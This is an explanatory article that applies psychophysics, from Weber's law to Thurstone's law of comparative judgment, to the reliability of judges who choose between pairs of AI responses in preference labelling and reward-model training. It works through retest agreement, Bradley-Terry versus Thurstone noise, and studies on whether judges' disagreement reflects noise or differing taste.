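# Psychophysical limits on telling similar AI responses apart

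## What is a judge doing when comparing two AI responses?

Companies that build AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, ask people to read pairs of responses and pick the better one. A person who does this is a judge, and a language model that does it is a model judge. The companies use these choices to train new models and rank existing ones. Judges mostly agree when one response is plainly better, but when the two are nearly equal in quality, a judge who sees the same pair twice may well choose differently the second time.

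Psychophysics, the study of how well people discriminate between stimuli, has dealt with this kind of unreliability since the nineteenth century. Early experimenters used weights, lights and pressure on the skin to measure how the ability to tell two things apart declines as the difference between them shrinks. In the 1920s the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone extended the method to things like handwriting and school essays, which is why it can be applied to AI responses.

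### The labelling task

In its simplest form, the task has one prompt, two responses and one choice. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces one of the earliest interfaces for this task, used by the AI company Anthropic in 2022. The judge talks with the model, receives two possible answers, and marks a preference between them. The judge can also write notes and rate the whole conversation. If the judge compares answers at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the chosen answer, so even a choice made on a whim affects what comes next.

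Interfaces differ in how much they let the judge express. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the judge must lean one way. Developers often reduce the answer to a binary label before training, as in the eight-point case and others that Lambert describes, so a slight preference for A counts the same as a strong one.

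The label's main use is to train a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the score. For each labelled pair the training procedure computes a penalty,

loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)),

where the two r's are the scores of the rejected and the chosen response, and then adjusts the reward model to make the penalty smaller. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points the loss is 2.13. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one item equal the difference between the two items' scores. Developers then train the language model itself towards responses that get high scores. With binary labels, nothing in the calculation records how sure the judge was.

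Rankings of finished systems are based on the same kind of vote. Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, compare responses from two models and can declare a tie.

### Why the responses are often close

Much of the similarity between paired responses comes from how developers make the pairs. The reward model will score outputs of the model being trained, so developers want comparisons between outputs from that model or a very similar one (called "on-policy" data). Two responses from one model to the same prompt differ only because the model picks its words with some randomness. If the model is strong and the question is routine, both responses will probably be correct and readable, so the judge has to choose based on other differences. Lambert notes that the responses to a prompt may all be correct or all incorrect, and that a model can still learn from well-labelled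 comparisons among them.

This argument is based on how the pairs arise, not on a measured rate, and it has exceptions. A model can solve a hard mathematics problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so its two responses differ widely. Developers can also choose pairs that differ more. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, pairs the highest-rated response to each prompt with a random lower-scoring one.

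Two responses can be close in content or close in quality. Lambert shows a screenshot of ChatGPT serving him two responses from different test versions, and remarks that they were very close in content, which made the preference hard to get right. The quality gap, written Δ, is the difference between two responses' average perceived quality. A close pair has a small Δ, whatever the two responses contain. For example, a sonnet and a limerick can be equally good birthday poems. A near-identical pair shares most of its content but may still have a large Δ, as when two copies of a program differ in a single line and one of them crashes.

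### Lifted weights and the psychometric function

The classic psychophysical experiment has the same structure as the labelling task. A participant lifts two cylinders, one weighing 100 g and the other slightly more, and says which is heavier. The cylinders have the same size, colour, texture and temperature, so only weight can guide the answer. The experimenter repeats this many times for each of several weight differences, varying which cylinder comes first, and records how often the participant is right.

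Plotting the proportion of correct answers against the difference gives the psychometric function. At zero difference the participant can only guess and is "right" half the time. As the difference grows the curve climbs towards 100%, and it does so smoothly. Suppose it has the shape of a cumulative normal curve, the standard assumption, and suppose this participant reaches 75% correct at a difference of 2 g. The rest of the curve follows:

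| Extra weight on top of 100 g | Expected correct choices |
|---|---|
| 0 g | 50% |
| 0.5 g | 57% |
| 1 g | 63% |
| 2 g | 75% |
| 4 g | 91% |
| 6 g | 98% |

The just-noticeable difference, or JND, is one point on this curve. It is usually defined as the difference at which people choose correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and perfection. In this example the JND is 2 g. The table shows that the participant still does better than chance at half a JND, so the name is misleading in suggesting that people perceive nothing below it. Thurstone, in *Psychophysical Analysis*, called the 75% figure arbitrary. With 90% as the criterion, the same curve would give a JND of 3.8 g.

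Nineteenth-century psychologists assumed a threshold, a smallest difference that could reach consciousness at all, but its existence was later disputed. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow saw that people's accuracy should depend on whether the threshold was real. If it was, people comparing differences below it should be wrong as often as right in the long run. If small random errors blurred each comparison instead, people should be right more than 50% of the time at every difference, by an amount that the probability curve fixes in advance.

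In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), Peirce and Jastrow tested their own ability to detect small differences in pressure. They adapted a post-office scale so that its beam pressed on a fingertip. An operator behind a screen added a small weight and then removed it, or did the reverse, with the order decided by a shuffled pack of cards. The subject had to name the order and rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that he had no preference and it seemed "nonsensical to answer at all".

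The errors followed the probability curve about as closely as Peirce and Jastrow could trace it. Their confidence ratings suggest that a person can feel no difference and still choose correctly more often than by chance. In one series, Peirce gave a confidence of 0 in 706 trials and was right in 62% of them. Jastrow, working with still smaller weights, gave a confidence of 0 in 1,560 trials and was right in about two thirds.

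The study's only subjects were its authors, and according to a footnote, the subject in the later sessions had begun unconsciously counting how many trials of each kind a set had contained, which may have helped his guesses. The study was also designed to test differences down to about a quarter of the size that gives 75% correct answers, so any conclusion about smaller differences is extrapolation. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a step anywhere near the conventional JND. So a judge who says "I can't see any difference" between two AI responses is reporting a feeling, and the judge's choice between them may still carry some information.

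### Weber's law and Fechner's scale

The 2 g in the example belongs to a standard of 100 g. With heavier weights the JND grows. The German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found in the early nineteenth century that it grows in proportion, and Weber's law puts this as

ΔI / I = k,

where I is the magnitude of the stimulus, ΔI the JND at that magnitude, and k a constant for the kind of stimulus. If k is 0.02, a person needs 2 g more to notice a change from 100 g and 20 g more to notice a change from 1,000 g. The same 2 g on top of 1,000 g is only a tenth of a JND, and on the curve above it would give about 53% correct, barely distinguishable from guessing.

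The value of k is less of a natural constant than the formula suggests, because it depends on the percentage of correct judgments used to define "noticeable". The textbook chapter *Psychophysics* gives about 1/30 for Weber's own experiments with weights, so his subjects could just tell 90 g from 93 g. That is well above 0.02, but on the curve in the table, a difference of 1/30 corresponds to about 87% correct. Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, therefore restated the law without the word "noticeable". In his version, the ratio between the two magnitudes is constant for any fixed proportion of correct judgments strictly between 0 and 100%. Whether anything similar holds for the quality of written responses is a separate empirical question.

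Gustav Fechner, a physicist who gave psychophysics its name, wanted more than a table of detectable differences. He wanted to measure sensation itself, and the JND offered a unit. The textbook version of his idea goes as follows. Assume that every JND adds the same amount of felt heaviness. Start at a weight I₀ and go up one JND at a time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 + k, so after n steps the weight is I₀(1 + k)ⁿ, and the number of steps up to any weight I is

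n = log(I / I₀) / log(1 + k).

With k = 0.02, going from 100 g to 200 g takes 35 JNDs, and going from 200 g to 400 g takes another 35, although the second range covers twice as many grams. So felt heaviness, counted in JNDs, rises with the logarithm of the weight.

Fechner's derivation, in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), is a little different. It starts from an equation for very small increments, in which the increase in sensation is proportional to the relative increase in the stimulus, and integrates it to get S = K log(I / I₀), where I₀ is now the weakest stimulus that produces any sensation. To make this plausible, Fechner pointed to a table of logarithms, where going from 10 to 11, from 100 to 110 or from 1,000 to 1,100 adds the same 0.0414 to the logarithm. Critics long accused him of confusing JNDs with these infinitesimal increments. Dzhafarov and Colonius think the charge rests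 on a misreading, though one that his terminology made easy.

Fechner's scale assumes that differences people notice equally often feel equally large. Thurstone rejected this assumption because some stimuli are harder to judge than others. People may confuse the two stimuli in one pair as often as those in another, even though the gap in the first pair feels larger on average, because its stimuli are more ambiguous. This hardly matters for brass cylinders that look and feel alike. It does matter for Thurstone's examples of English compositions, sewing samples and oriental rugs, and surely for AI responses too.

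### Stimuli without a physical magnitude

The experiments so far have relied on a known physical measurement, such as one cylinder weighing 100 g and the other 102 g. People can also rank handwriting specimens by excellence with fair consistency, but as Thurstone observed, probably no single physical variable corresponds to the excellence they see. The same goes for AI responses. A response's word count and number of factual errors may both influence a judge, but neither is the same as its quality, and a judge may trade some accuracy for clarity in one comparison and refuse to in the next.

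Picking a measurable stand-in does not solve the problem. Thurstone warned that a researcher who is free to choose the physical variable can make Fechner's law come out true by choosing whichever variable gives a logarithm. (His illustration, the diameter of circles as against their area, is an unlucky one: area goes with the square of diameter, so a logarithmic law in one is also a logarithmic law in the other. The warning holds for less obliging pairs of variables.)

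There is also usually no correct answer when a judge compares AI responses. With weights, a balance shows which cylinder is heavier, and "75% correct" means agreeing with the balance in 75% of trials. Some prompts allow a similar check. A mathematics problem has a solution, and a program can check whether each sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, as one of Lambert's examples requires. Developers can also create the label automatically in these cases. For most comparisons, though, a judge's choice can be checked only against other choices. Thurstone accepted this in his own method, where the proportions are "merely proportions of similar judgments". For AI responses, the 75% point therefore has to mean that one response is chosen in three out of four comparisons, which doesn't guarantee that it is better.

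In an experiment with weights, the experimenter knows the difference between two cylinders and observes how often people choose each one. Thurstone reversed this procedure so that it works when only the choices are known, as with handwriting or AI responses. The researcher uses the proportions of choices to calculate a distance on a psychological scale, which for two responses is the quality gap Δ. His law of comparative judgment is the equation for this calculation. It needs no physical measurement, but it does need an account of why one person might choose differently when comparing the same two things again.

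## Why does the same judge contradict earlier choices?

A judge's impression of the same response varies from one reading to the next. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone based his law on this variation. When two handwriting specimens are nearly equal, a small change in how good each one looks is enough to reverse the choice, even if the judge was careful both times.

### Perceived quality on one occasion

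Thurstone's law starts from the discriminal process, which is whatever happens in a person that makes one specimen seem better than another. The law is the same whether this process is psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. When a judge reads an AI response, the outcome of the process is the quality the judge perceives on that occasion.

Perceived quality varies around an average, and the standard deviation of that variation is called the discriminal dispersion, σ. A one-line answer naming a capital city probably has a small dispersion. A long answer with a good opening and a doubtful ending may have a large one, because the judge's impression depends on which part they pay more attention to. Thurstone called a stimulus with a large dispersion ambiguous.

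The discriminal difference is the perceived quality of one response minus that of the other on a single occasion. Suppose response A's perceived quality averages 5.5 and B's averages 5.0, so the quality gap Δ is 0.5. On Monday the judge perceives A as 5.9 and B as 4.8, a difference of +1.1, and picks A. On Thursday the same judge perceives A as 5.2 and B as 5.6, a difference of −0.4, and picks B, even though the quality gap is still 0.5.

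### From fluctuations to a probability

Write the perceived qualities as S₁ + e₁ and S₂ + e₂, where the S's are the averages and the e's are the fluctuations on one occasion. The discriminal difference is then Δ + (e₁ − e₂). If the fluctuations have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, the standard deviation of their difference is the comparison noise,

σ_d = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

The judge prefers the first response whenever the discriminal difference is positive, that is, whenever e₁ − e₂ is greater than −Δ. If e₁ − e₂ follows a normal curve, the probability of this is

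P(1 preferred) = Φ(Δ / σ_d),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Thurstone wrote the same equation the other way round, as S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂σ_d, where x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that matches the observed proportion of choices (0.67 for 75%, 1.28 for 90%).

Suppose that in the example both dispersions are 1 and the fluctuations are independent. Then σ_d is 1.41 and the judge picks A 64% of the time. If B is more ambiguous, with a dispersion of 2, the judge picks A 59% of the time, although the averages are unchanged. Fluctuations that raise or lower both responses together cancel out, which should matter most for near-identical pairs. With both dispersions at 1 and r at 0.5, the judge picks A 69% of the time.

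Thurstone insisted that the normal curve was part of the definition of the scale and therefore not an assumption. The psychological scale has no existence before the measurement, so he spaced it in whatever way makes the fluctuations of a given specimen normal. For a single specimen this can always be done. The empirical claim is that the same spacing also works for every other specimen that people might confuse with it, and Thurstone admitted that he had no proof of this. He relied on the fact that normal curves gave scale values in close agreement with experimental data. (There is also a small gap in the mathematics. The difference between two normal quantities is sure to be normal if they are independent, but if they are correlated it need not be.)

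The formula also explains Thurstone's remark that the JND is "contingent on the fact that an observer is not consistent". Without fluctuations, σ_d would be zero and the judge would always pick the better response, however small the difference. With fluctuations, the judge picks the better response 75% of the time when Δ / σ_d is 0.674, so the JND is 0.674σ_d. A person who needs a 2 g difference to pick the heavier cylinder 75% of the time has a comparison noise of about 3 g. On this view the JND measures how inconsistent someone is, which fits Peirce and Jastrow's evidence against a threshold.

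### Five cases

A single pair yields only one observed proportion, which is not enough to solve the full equation for its four unknowns: a gap, two dispersions and a correlation. Thurstone described five cases, most of which add assumptions to reduce the unknowns to a manageable number.

| Case | What it assumes or changes |
|---|---|
| I | One judge compares every pair many times; r is the same for all pairs |
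| II | Many judges compare every pair once; perceived quality is normally distributed across the group |
| III | As above, with r = 0 |
| IV | As in Case III, and the dispersions differ only moderately |
| V | As in Case III, and the dispersions are all equal |

Case I is solvable if there are enough specimens. Five specimens form ten pairs, which give ten equations. One specimen serves as the zero point and its dispersion as the unit, which leaves nine unknowns: four scale values, four dispersions and r. But one person has to judge each pair often enough to produce a reliable proportion, and few people would read the same two AI responses fifty times.

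In Case II, a researcher can have many judges compare each pair once instead of having one judge compare it many times, as in Case I. Thurstone considered Case II less certain, and safe only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features.

For Case III, Thurstone had to argue that the fluctuations are uncorrelated (r = 0). A person in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual, which makes r positive, but contrast makes r negative because an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. Thurstone did not measure r, but he judged it safe to assume r = 0 for complex specimens such as handwriting and children's drawings because he expected contrast to be slight for them.

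Case IV replaces the square root √(σ₁² + σ₂²) with 0.707(σ₁ + σ₂), which made the arithmetic manageable in 1927. The approximation is only 2% too low when one dispersion is 1.5 times the other.

Case V is the simplest case and the closest to current practice with AI responses. If both dispersions equal σ and r is 0, then σ_d = √2σ, and the judge prefers the better response with probability p = Φ(Δ / 1.414σ). The JND is therefore about 0.95σ. If the judge compares the same pair twice and the choices are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² and contradict each other otherwise.

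| Quality gap | Better response chosen | Second choice contradicts the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2σ | 56% | 49% |
| 0.5σ | 64% | 46% |
| σ | 76% | 36% |
| 2σ | 92% | 14% |
| 3σ | 98% | 3% |

At a gap of 0.2σ, an attentive judge contradicts an earlier choice about 49% of the time, and someone tossing a coin would do so 50% of the time. This makes contradictions a poor way to detect a small preference. Distinguishing the two rates with reasonable confidence (two standard errors, using unrounded percentages) would take about 25,000 repeated comparisons of pairs with this gap. Counting how often the judge picks each response would take about 320 judgments, because the difference to detect is then 56% against 50%.

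Thurstone warned against assuming equal dispersions without a test, and he later ran one. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), 250 Chicago high-school pupils judged all 78 pairs from a list of 13 nationalities and races, underlining the one in each pair they would rather associate with. Even on this contentious subject, the proportions calculated from Case V, which assumes equal dispersions, missed the observed ones by only 3.6 percentage points on average. Case III, with a separate dispersion for each group, reduced the average error to 2.5 points. Some of that improvement was expected because Case III has twelve more adjustable numbers, which he fitted to the same data.

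### The Bradley-Terry model

Reward models use the Bradley-Terry model instead of Thurstone's normal curve. It gives the probability of preferring the first response as

P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two responses' scores. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, describe both models as members of one family, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise and people pick the option with the larger total. Normal noise gives Thurstone's model. Bradley-Terry results from Gumbel noise, whose distribution is a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right.

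The derivation is short. The probability that Gumbel noise falls below x is exp(−e^−x). If a judge perceives the first response at level x, the second falls below it with probability exp(−e^−(x − s₂)). Multiplying this by the probability density of the first response at x, adding up over all x, and substituting u = e^−x gives

P(1 preferred) = ∫₀^∞ e^s₁ · exp(−u(e^s₁ + e^s₂)) du = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂).

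Dividing top and bottom by e^s₁ gives the formula above. Subtracting one noise from the other cancels their lopsidedness, so the difference follows the logistic, a symmetrical curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal.

For close pairs the two models are practically the same. The table compares them after scaling both to reach 75% at one JND.

| Quality gap | Normal noise (Thurstone) | Logistic noise (Bradley-Terry) |
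|---|---|---|
| 0.25 JND | 56.7% | 56.8% |
| 0.5 JND | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| 1 JND | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 JND | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| 4 JND | 99.7% | 98.8% |

Telling 63.2% from 63.4% would take more than 200,000 judgments. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models differ more in their predictions when one response is plainly better. When two responses are four JNDs apart, Bradley-Terry predicts that judges choose the worse one about 1.2% of the time, more than three times the rate Thurstone's model predicts.

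In the Bradley-Terry version, each additional JND multiplies the odds by three, so one JND is always ln 3, or about 1.10 points of score. The penalty used to train reward models is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the label. If a dataset contains the same pair twice with opposite labels, the total penalty for that pair is smallest when the two scores are equal. With three labels for A and one for B, it is smallest when A's score is 1.10 higher. Training on contradictory labels therefore reduces the gap between the scores, whatever caused the contradiction.

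### What choices cannot reveal

A judge picks the better response 69% of the time when the gap (Δ) is 0.5 and the comparison noise (σ_d) is 1, and also when the gap is 1 and the noise is 2. The responses are closer together and the judge is steadier in the first case, but the choices look the same. A researcher can therefore recover only the ratio Δ / σ_d from choices between two responses. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the size of the noise in advance, so its score differences are already ratios of this kind.

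The zero point of the scale is arbitrary too. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that choices can identify only differences between rewards. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Under Case III, a researcher who compares at least four responses to one prompt can estimate which are more ambiguous than others. But the gaps between responses are still measured in units of dispersion, so if all the judges became twice as erratic, every gap would appear to shrink by half. For the same reason, a reward model trained on labels from careless judges will tend to learn smaller score differences than one trained on careful judges' labels, even if both groups have the same opinions about the responses. A score difference near zero may mean that the pair is close, or that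 the people who labelled such pairs were inconsistent.

### Asking the same judge twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest with AI responses. Participants recruited online compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One response in each pair drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. Participants could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them rejudged a total of 75 pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

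Solving A = p² + (1 − p)² converts the agreement rate A into a choice probability, p = ½ + ½√(2A − 1).

| First choice | Same response preferred again | Agreement A | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 |

Judges who fail to repeat their choice about one time in three may still favour one response four times out of five (p = 0.80). This p is higher than the agreement rate because a retest compares two noisy choices, and either may go against the judge's usual preference. If Thurstone's Case V holds, a p of 0.80 corresponds to a quality gap of about 1.2 just-noticeable differences (JNDs).

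The same reasoning applies when agreement serves as a benchmark for a reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on "much better" pairs as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. But a predictor that always picked the response a judge usually prefers would match a single choice with probability p, which is about 85% here. The model may therefore have considerably more room for improvement than the comparison suggests.

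These numbers are rough because they rest on only 75 comparisons. The 95% interval for overall agreement runs from 57% to 77%, which puts p between 0.68 and 0.87. For "slightly better" choices the interval is 41% to 75%, so the data are compatible with random choice. The difference between "much" and "slightly" could also be chance. If both groups were equally consistent, a difference this large would turn up about one time in six. These calculations treat the 75 comparisons as independent, but they come from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is larger.

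The conversion also assumes that every pair has the same p. If judges instead had a firm preference in 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the other 64%, agreement would still be 68%, but the average p would be 0.68. If repeats are independent, the average p lies between the agreement rate and the converted value, which here means between 0.68 and 0.80. Independence is doubtful, because people may remember after three days what they chose, especially when the question was their own. Memory would raise agreement and make the judges seem more consistent than they are.

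Splitting the results by the strength of the first choice may make the two kinds of pairs in the table look more different than they are. On Thurstone's account, a judge says "much better" when the discriminal difference is large on that occasion, either because the quality gap is large or because fluctuations happened to increase the difference. The first choices in this group are therefore more reliable than a fresh choice on the same pairs would be, so 0.85 is probably too high. By the same argument, 0.71 is probably too low.

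Ties, by contrast, would lower the measured agreement. None of the 75 first choices was a tie, but participants could call a pair "about the same" the second time, and that counted as a failure to agree. The results do not separate these ties from outright reversals. If 8 of the 24 failures were ties, agreement among the remaining pairs would be 76% and p would be 0.86. The researchers used a language model to pick pairs that differed substantially in content, so the retest probably included few near-identical pairs. Selecting for content differences shows little about how close the responses in each pair were in quality.

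### Larger sets of repeated judgments

A larger set of repeated judgments of AI responses consists of ratings, not choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI responses on a 100-point scale, for cases in which one person had rated very similar material twice. In 136 of the 683 pairs they found (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and model were identical, and the ratings differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

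In principle, repeated ratings are more informative than repeated choices, because their spread directly estimates a response's discriminal dispersion in rating points. The 44 cases can't provide this estimate, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having ratings that differed. They can't provide a rate of inconsistency either, without the number of identical repeats that agreed. The 20% figure also depends heavily on the method of averaging, since the median judge was inconsistent on 56% of pairs.

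Machine translation researchers have been asking people to repeat judgments for longer, and some of those judgments were choices. In a 2011 evaluation campaign, people ranked the outputs of five translation systems at a time, which gives ten pairwise comparisons, and the organisers repeated enough of these to measure how consistent people were with themselves. The translations came from much older systems, so the results may not carry over to today's AI responses. More recent translation studies repeat other kinds of judgment. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators marked the errors in the same translated documents again after two months, and *Contrastive ESA* (2026) measures the difference between one person's two scores for the same translation. Neither study yields a choice probability for a pair of responses.

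*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asks people how similar two AI responses are, not which is better. But its retest swaps the positions of the two responses when a pair comes back after a delay, and this is worth copying because it makes a habit of picking one side easy to detect. Consider a judge who has no preference between two responses but picks the one on the left 84% of the time. If the positions stay the same, this judge will choose the same response twice in 73% of cases, about as often as the participants who said "much better". If the positions are swapped, the figure drops to 27%.

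### Noise or no preference at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt Thurstone's assumption that a judge's impressions always fluctuate around something stable. They cite survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. But they object that a model with random noise doesn't distinguish this person from someone who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it, or from someone whose choices depend on the wording or the order of presentation.

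Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 PRISM cases as "non-attitudes", meaning ratings with no underlying preference, and 14 as preferences that people construct on the spot. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were classified as non-attitudes. This result adds little, because the sorting involved asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. Replies to "Hello" are also an odd test of whether people have preferences between two substantial answers. Where one response is clearly better, they expect stable preferences.

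Repeating the same comparison can't distinguish a judge who has no preference from one who has thought hard about two responses and finds them equally good. In Thurstone's terms, Δ is zero in both cases, so both judges pick each response half the time. Changing the conditions may help. If a judge's choices reverse when the responses swap places, or when the instructions use different words for the same criterion, the variation isn't random, and collecting more labels in the same way won't average it out.

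Inattention is a simpler cause of contradictions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a judge who either considers a pair carefully or picks at random, and they propose monitoring judges by their consistency with themselves. Such lapses, unlike Thurstone's noise, are easiest to see when one response is far better. A judge who picks at random 10% of the time and is otherwise certain will choose the better response 95% of the time, and will contradict an earlier choice in nearly 10% of repeats. On a close pair with a p of 0.56, the same lapses lower p by about half a percentage point. Repeating easy pairs is therefore a better test of attention than repeating close ones, on which a careful judge is almost as inconsistent as a careless one.

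Developers seldom have repeated judgments from the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM partly because the same person rarely judges the same output twice in the more widely used preference datasets. When labels for a pair conflict in those datasets, they usually come from different people, as in Thurstone's Case II. Developers cannot tell from the proportions alone whether each judge wavered or consistent judges disagreed with one another.

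## Is disagreement between judges noise or a difference of taste?

If ten judges compare two birthday poems and split five to five, the poems may be so close that everyone is guessing. Or perhaps five judges prefer limericks, five prefer sonnets, and none is in any doubt. A group divided like this breaks the condition Thurstone set for pooling judges in Case II. Judges of AI responses could divide in the same way if some prefer short answers and others don't. If they disagree mainly for reasons like this, their disagreement shows little about how well they can tell responses apart.

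### Asking the same judges again

If half the judges always prefer A and half always prefer B, the group splits 50/50, just as it would if every judge guessed. Showing the same judges the pair again distinguishes the two cases, because judges with fixed preferences repeat their choices 100% of the time and guessers repeat theirs 50% of the time. Recruiting more judges doesn't distinguish them, because two different judges agree half the time in both cases.

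Most groups probably fall somewhere in between. Let each judge have a personal quality gap, which varies across the group around the average Δ with standard deviation ω, and let each comparison add noise σ_d. If both follow a normal curve, the share of judges who choose the first response is

P = Φ(Δ / √(ω² + σ_d²)).

This has the same form as Thurstone's equation, so if each judge compares a pair only once, the choices yield one combined figure for taste and noise. Having judges compare the same pair again can separate the two. Let ρ = ω² / (ω² + σ_d²) be the share of the variance that comes from taste. In an evenly split group (Δ = 0), a judge repeats an earlier choice with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

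| Share of variance from taste | Same judge agrees on a retest | Two different judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 58% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 75% | 77% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If each judge picks A with a personal probability p, and repeated choices are independent, then the rate at which a judge agrees with their own earlier choice exceeds the rate at which different judges agree by exactly twice the variance of p across the group. This holds without assuming a normal curve.

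Because Δ is an average over judges, it can be small even when every judge strongly prefers one of the two responses. A reward model trained on the labels learns nearly equal scores for the pair whether the judges were guessing or had firm but opposing preferences. Users lose nothing by getting either response if the judges were guessing, but each response would disappoint half of them if the preferences were firm.

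Consistency doesn't prove that a judge is expressing a taste, since someone who overlooks the same programming error twice is also consistent. So is a judge who always takes "helpful" to mean informative while a colleague takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a retest can't detect such differences in interpretation, and that the remedy is clearer instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language labelling, sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the judges. It also separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation.

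### Ten reasons for disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct case for taste. It uses two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four judges compared each pair of responses and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five judges scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the score differences into preferences. By the paper's definition, preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

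The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
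| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and fabrications | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from underspecified tasks or response style, and reflects individual preferences more than mistakes. They say that factors "such as" complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. (Those three add up to at most 68% in MultiPref, so the figure must include other causes, presumably format among them.)

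The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from their own reading of the pairs, and they didn't retest the judges. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A difference in length also doesn't prove that length divided the judges, because the counts cover only pairs with disagreement, and pairs on which everyone agreed may differ in length just as often.

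Zhang and colleagues left out every pair on which all the judges reported either a tie or a slight preference. Under Thurstone's model, noise is most likely to produce disagreement on these close pairs, so the 39% and 24% figures omit much of that disagreement.

Noise can also produce strong preferences in opposite directions, although these look like better evidence of taste. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one judge significantly preferred one response and at least one significantly preferred the other. If four judges with the same taste compared equally good responses, and each said "significantly better" whenever the perceived difference exceeded one σ_d, strong opposing preferences would appear in 22% of pairs. With a threshold of 1.5σ_d, the figure would be 5%. The labels alone don't show which threshold judges use.

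Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small differences in reward-model scores identify the pairs that judges disagree on, as they should if those pairs are simply close. They measured how often a method ranks a pair that judges disagree on above one that they don't, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Score differences from a standard Bradley-Terry model did this 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. A model that predicts both an average and a spread for each response, and combines the spreads as in Thurstone's equation, reached 62% and 58%.

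The text of the responses contains some information about disagreement that score differences don't capture. This fits the view that disagreement reflects taste, but a single judge's impression of an ambiguous response would also vary widely from one reading to the next (a large discriminal dispersion). The test also didn't count pairs as diverging when the opposing preferences were only slight, which put score differences at a disadvantage.

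### Experts and crowd workers

MultiPref's four judges were two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used this split to test whether the choice of judges changes the labels. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the other differences one group chose a winner while the other called a tie. Results were similar in a second dataset, MT-Bench, where its authors and outside experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

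These figures may not mean that experts and crowd workers want different things, because two judges can agree by luck, and so can the two they are compared with. Suppose all four judges are interchangeable, and for every pair of responses each independently picks one response with probability 65%, the other with 16%, and a tie with 19%. The table compares the results this would produce with Jha's.

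| | Interchangeable judges | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts disagree | 52% | 50.1% |
| Unanimous groups give different labels | 23% | 23.6% |
| Unanimous groups name opposite winners | 9% | 9.2% |

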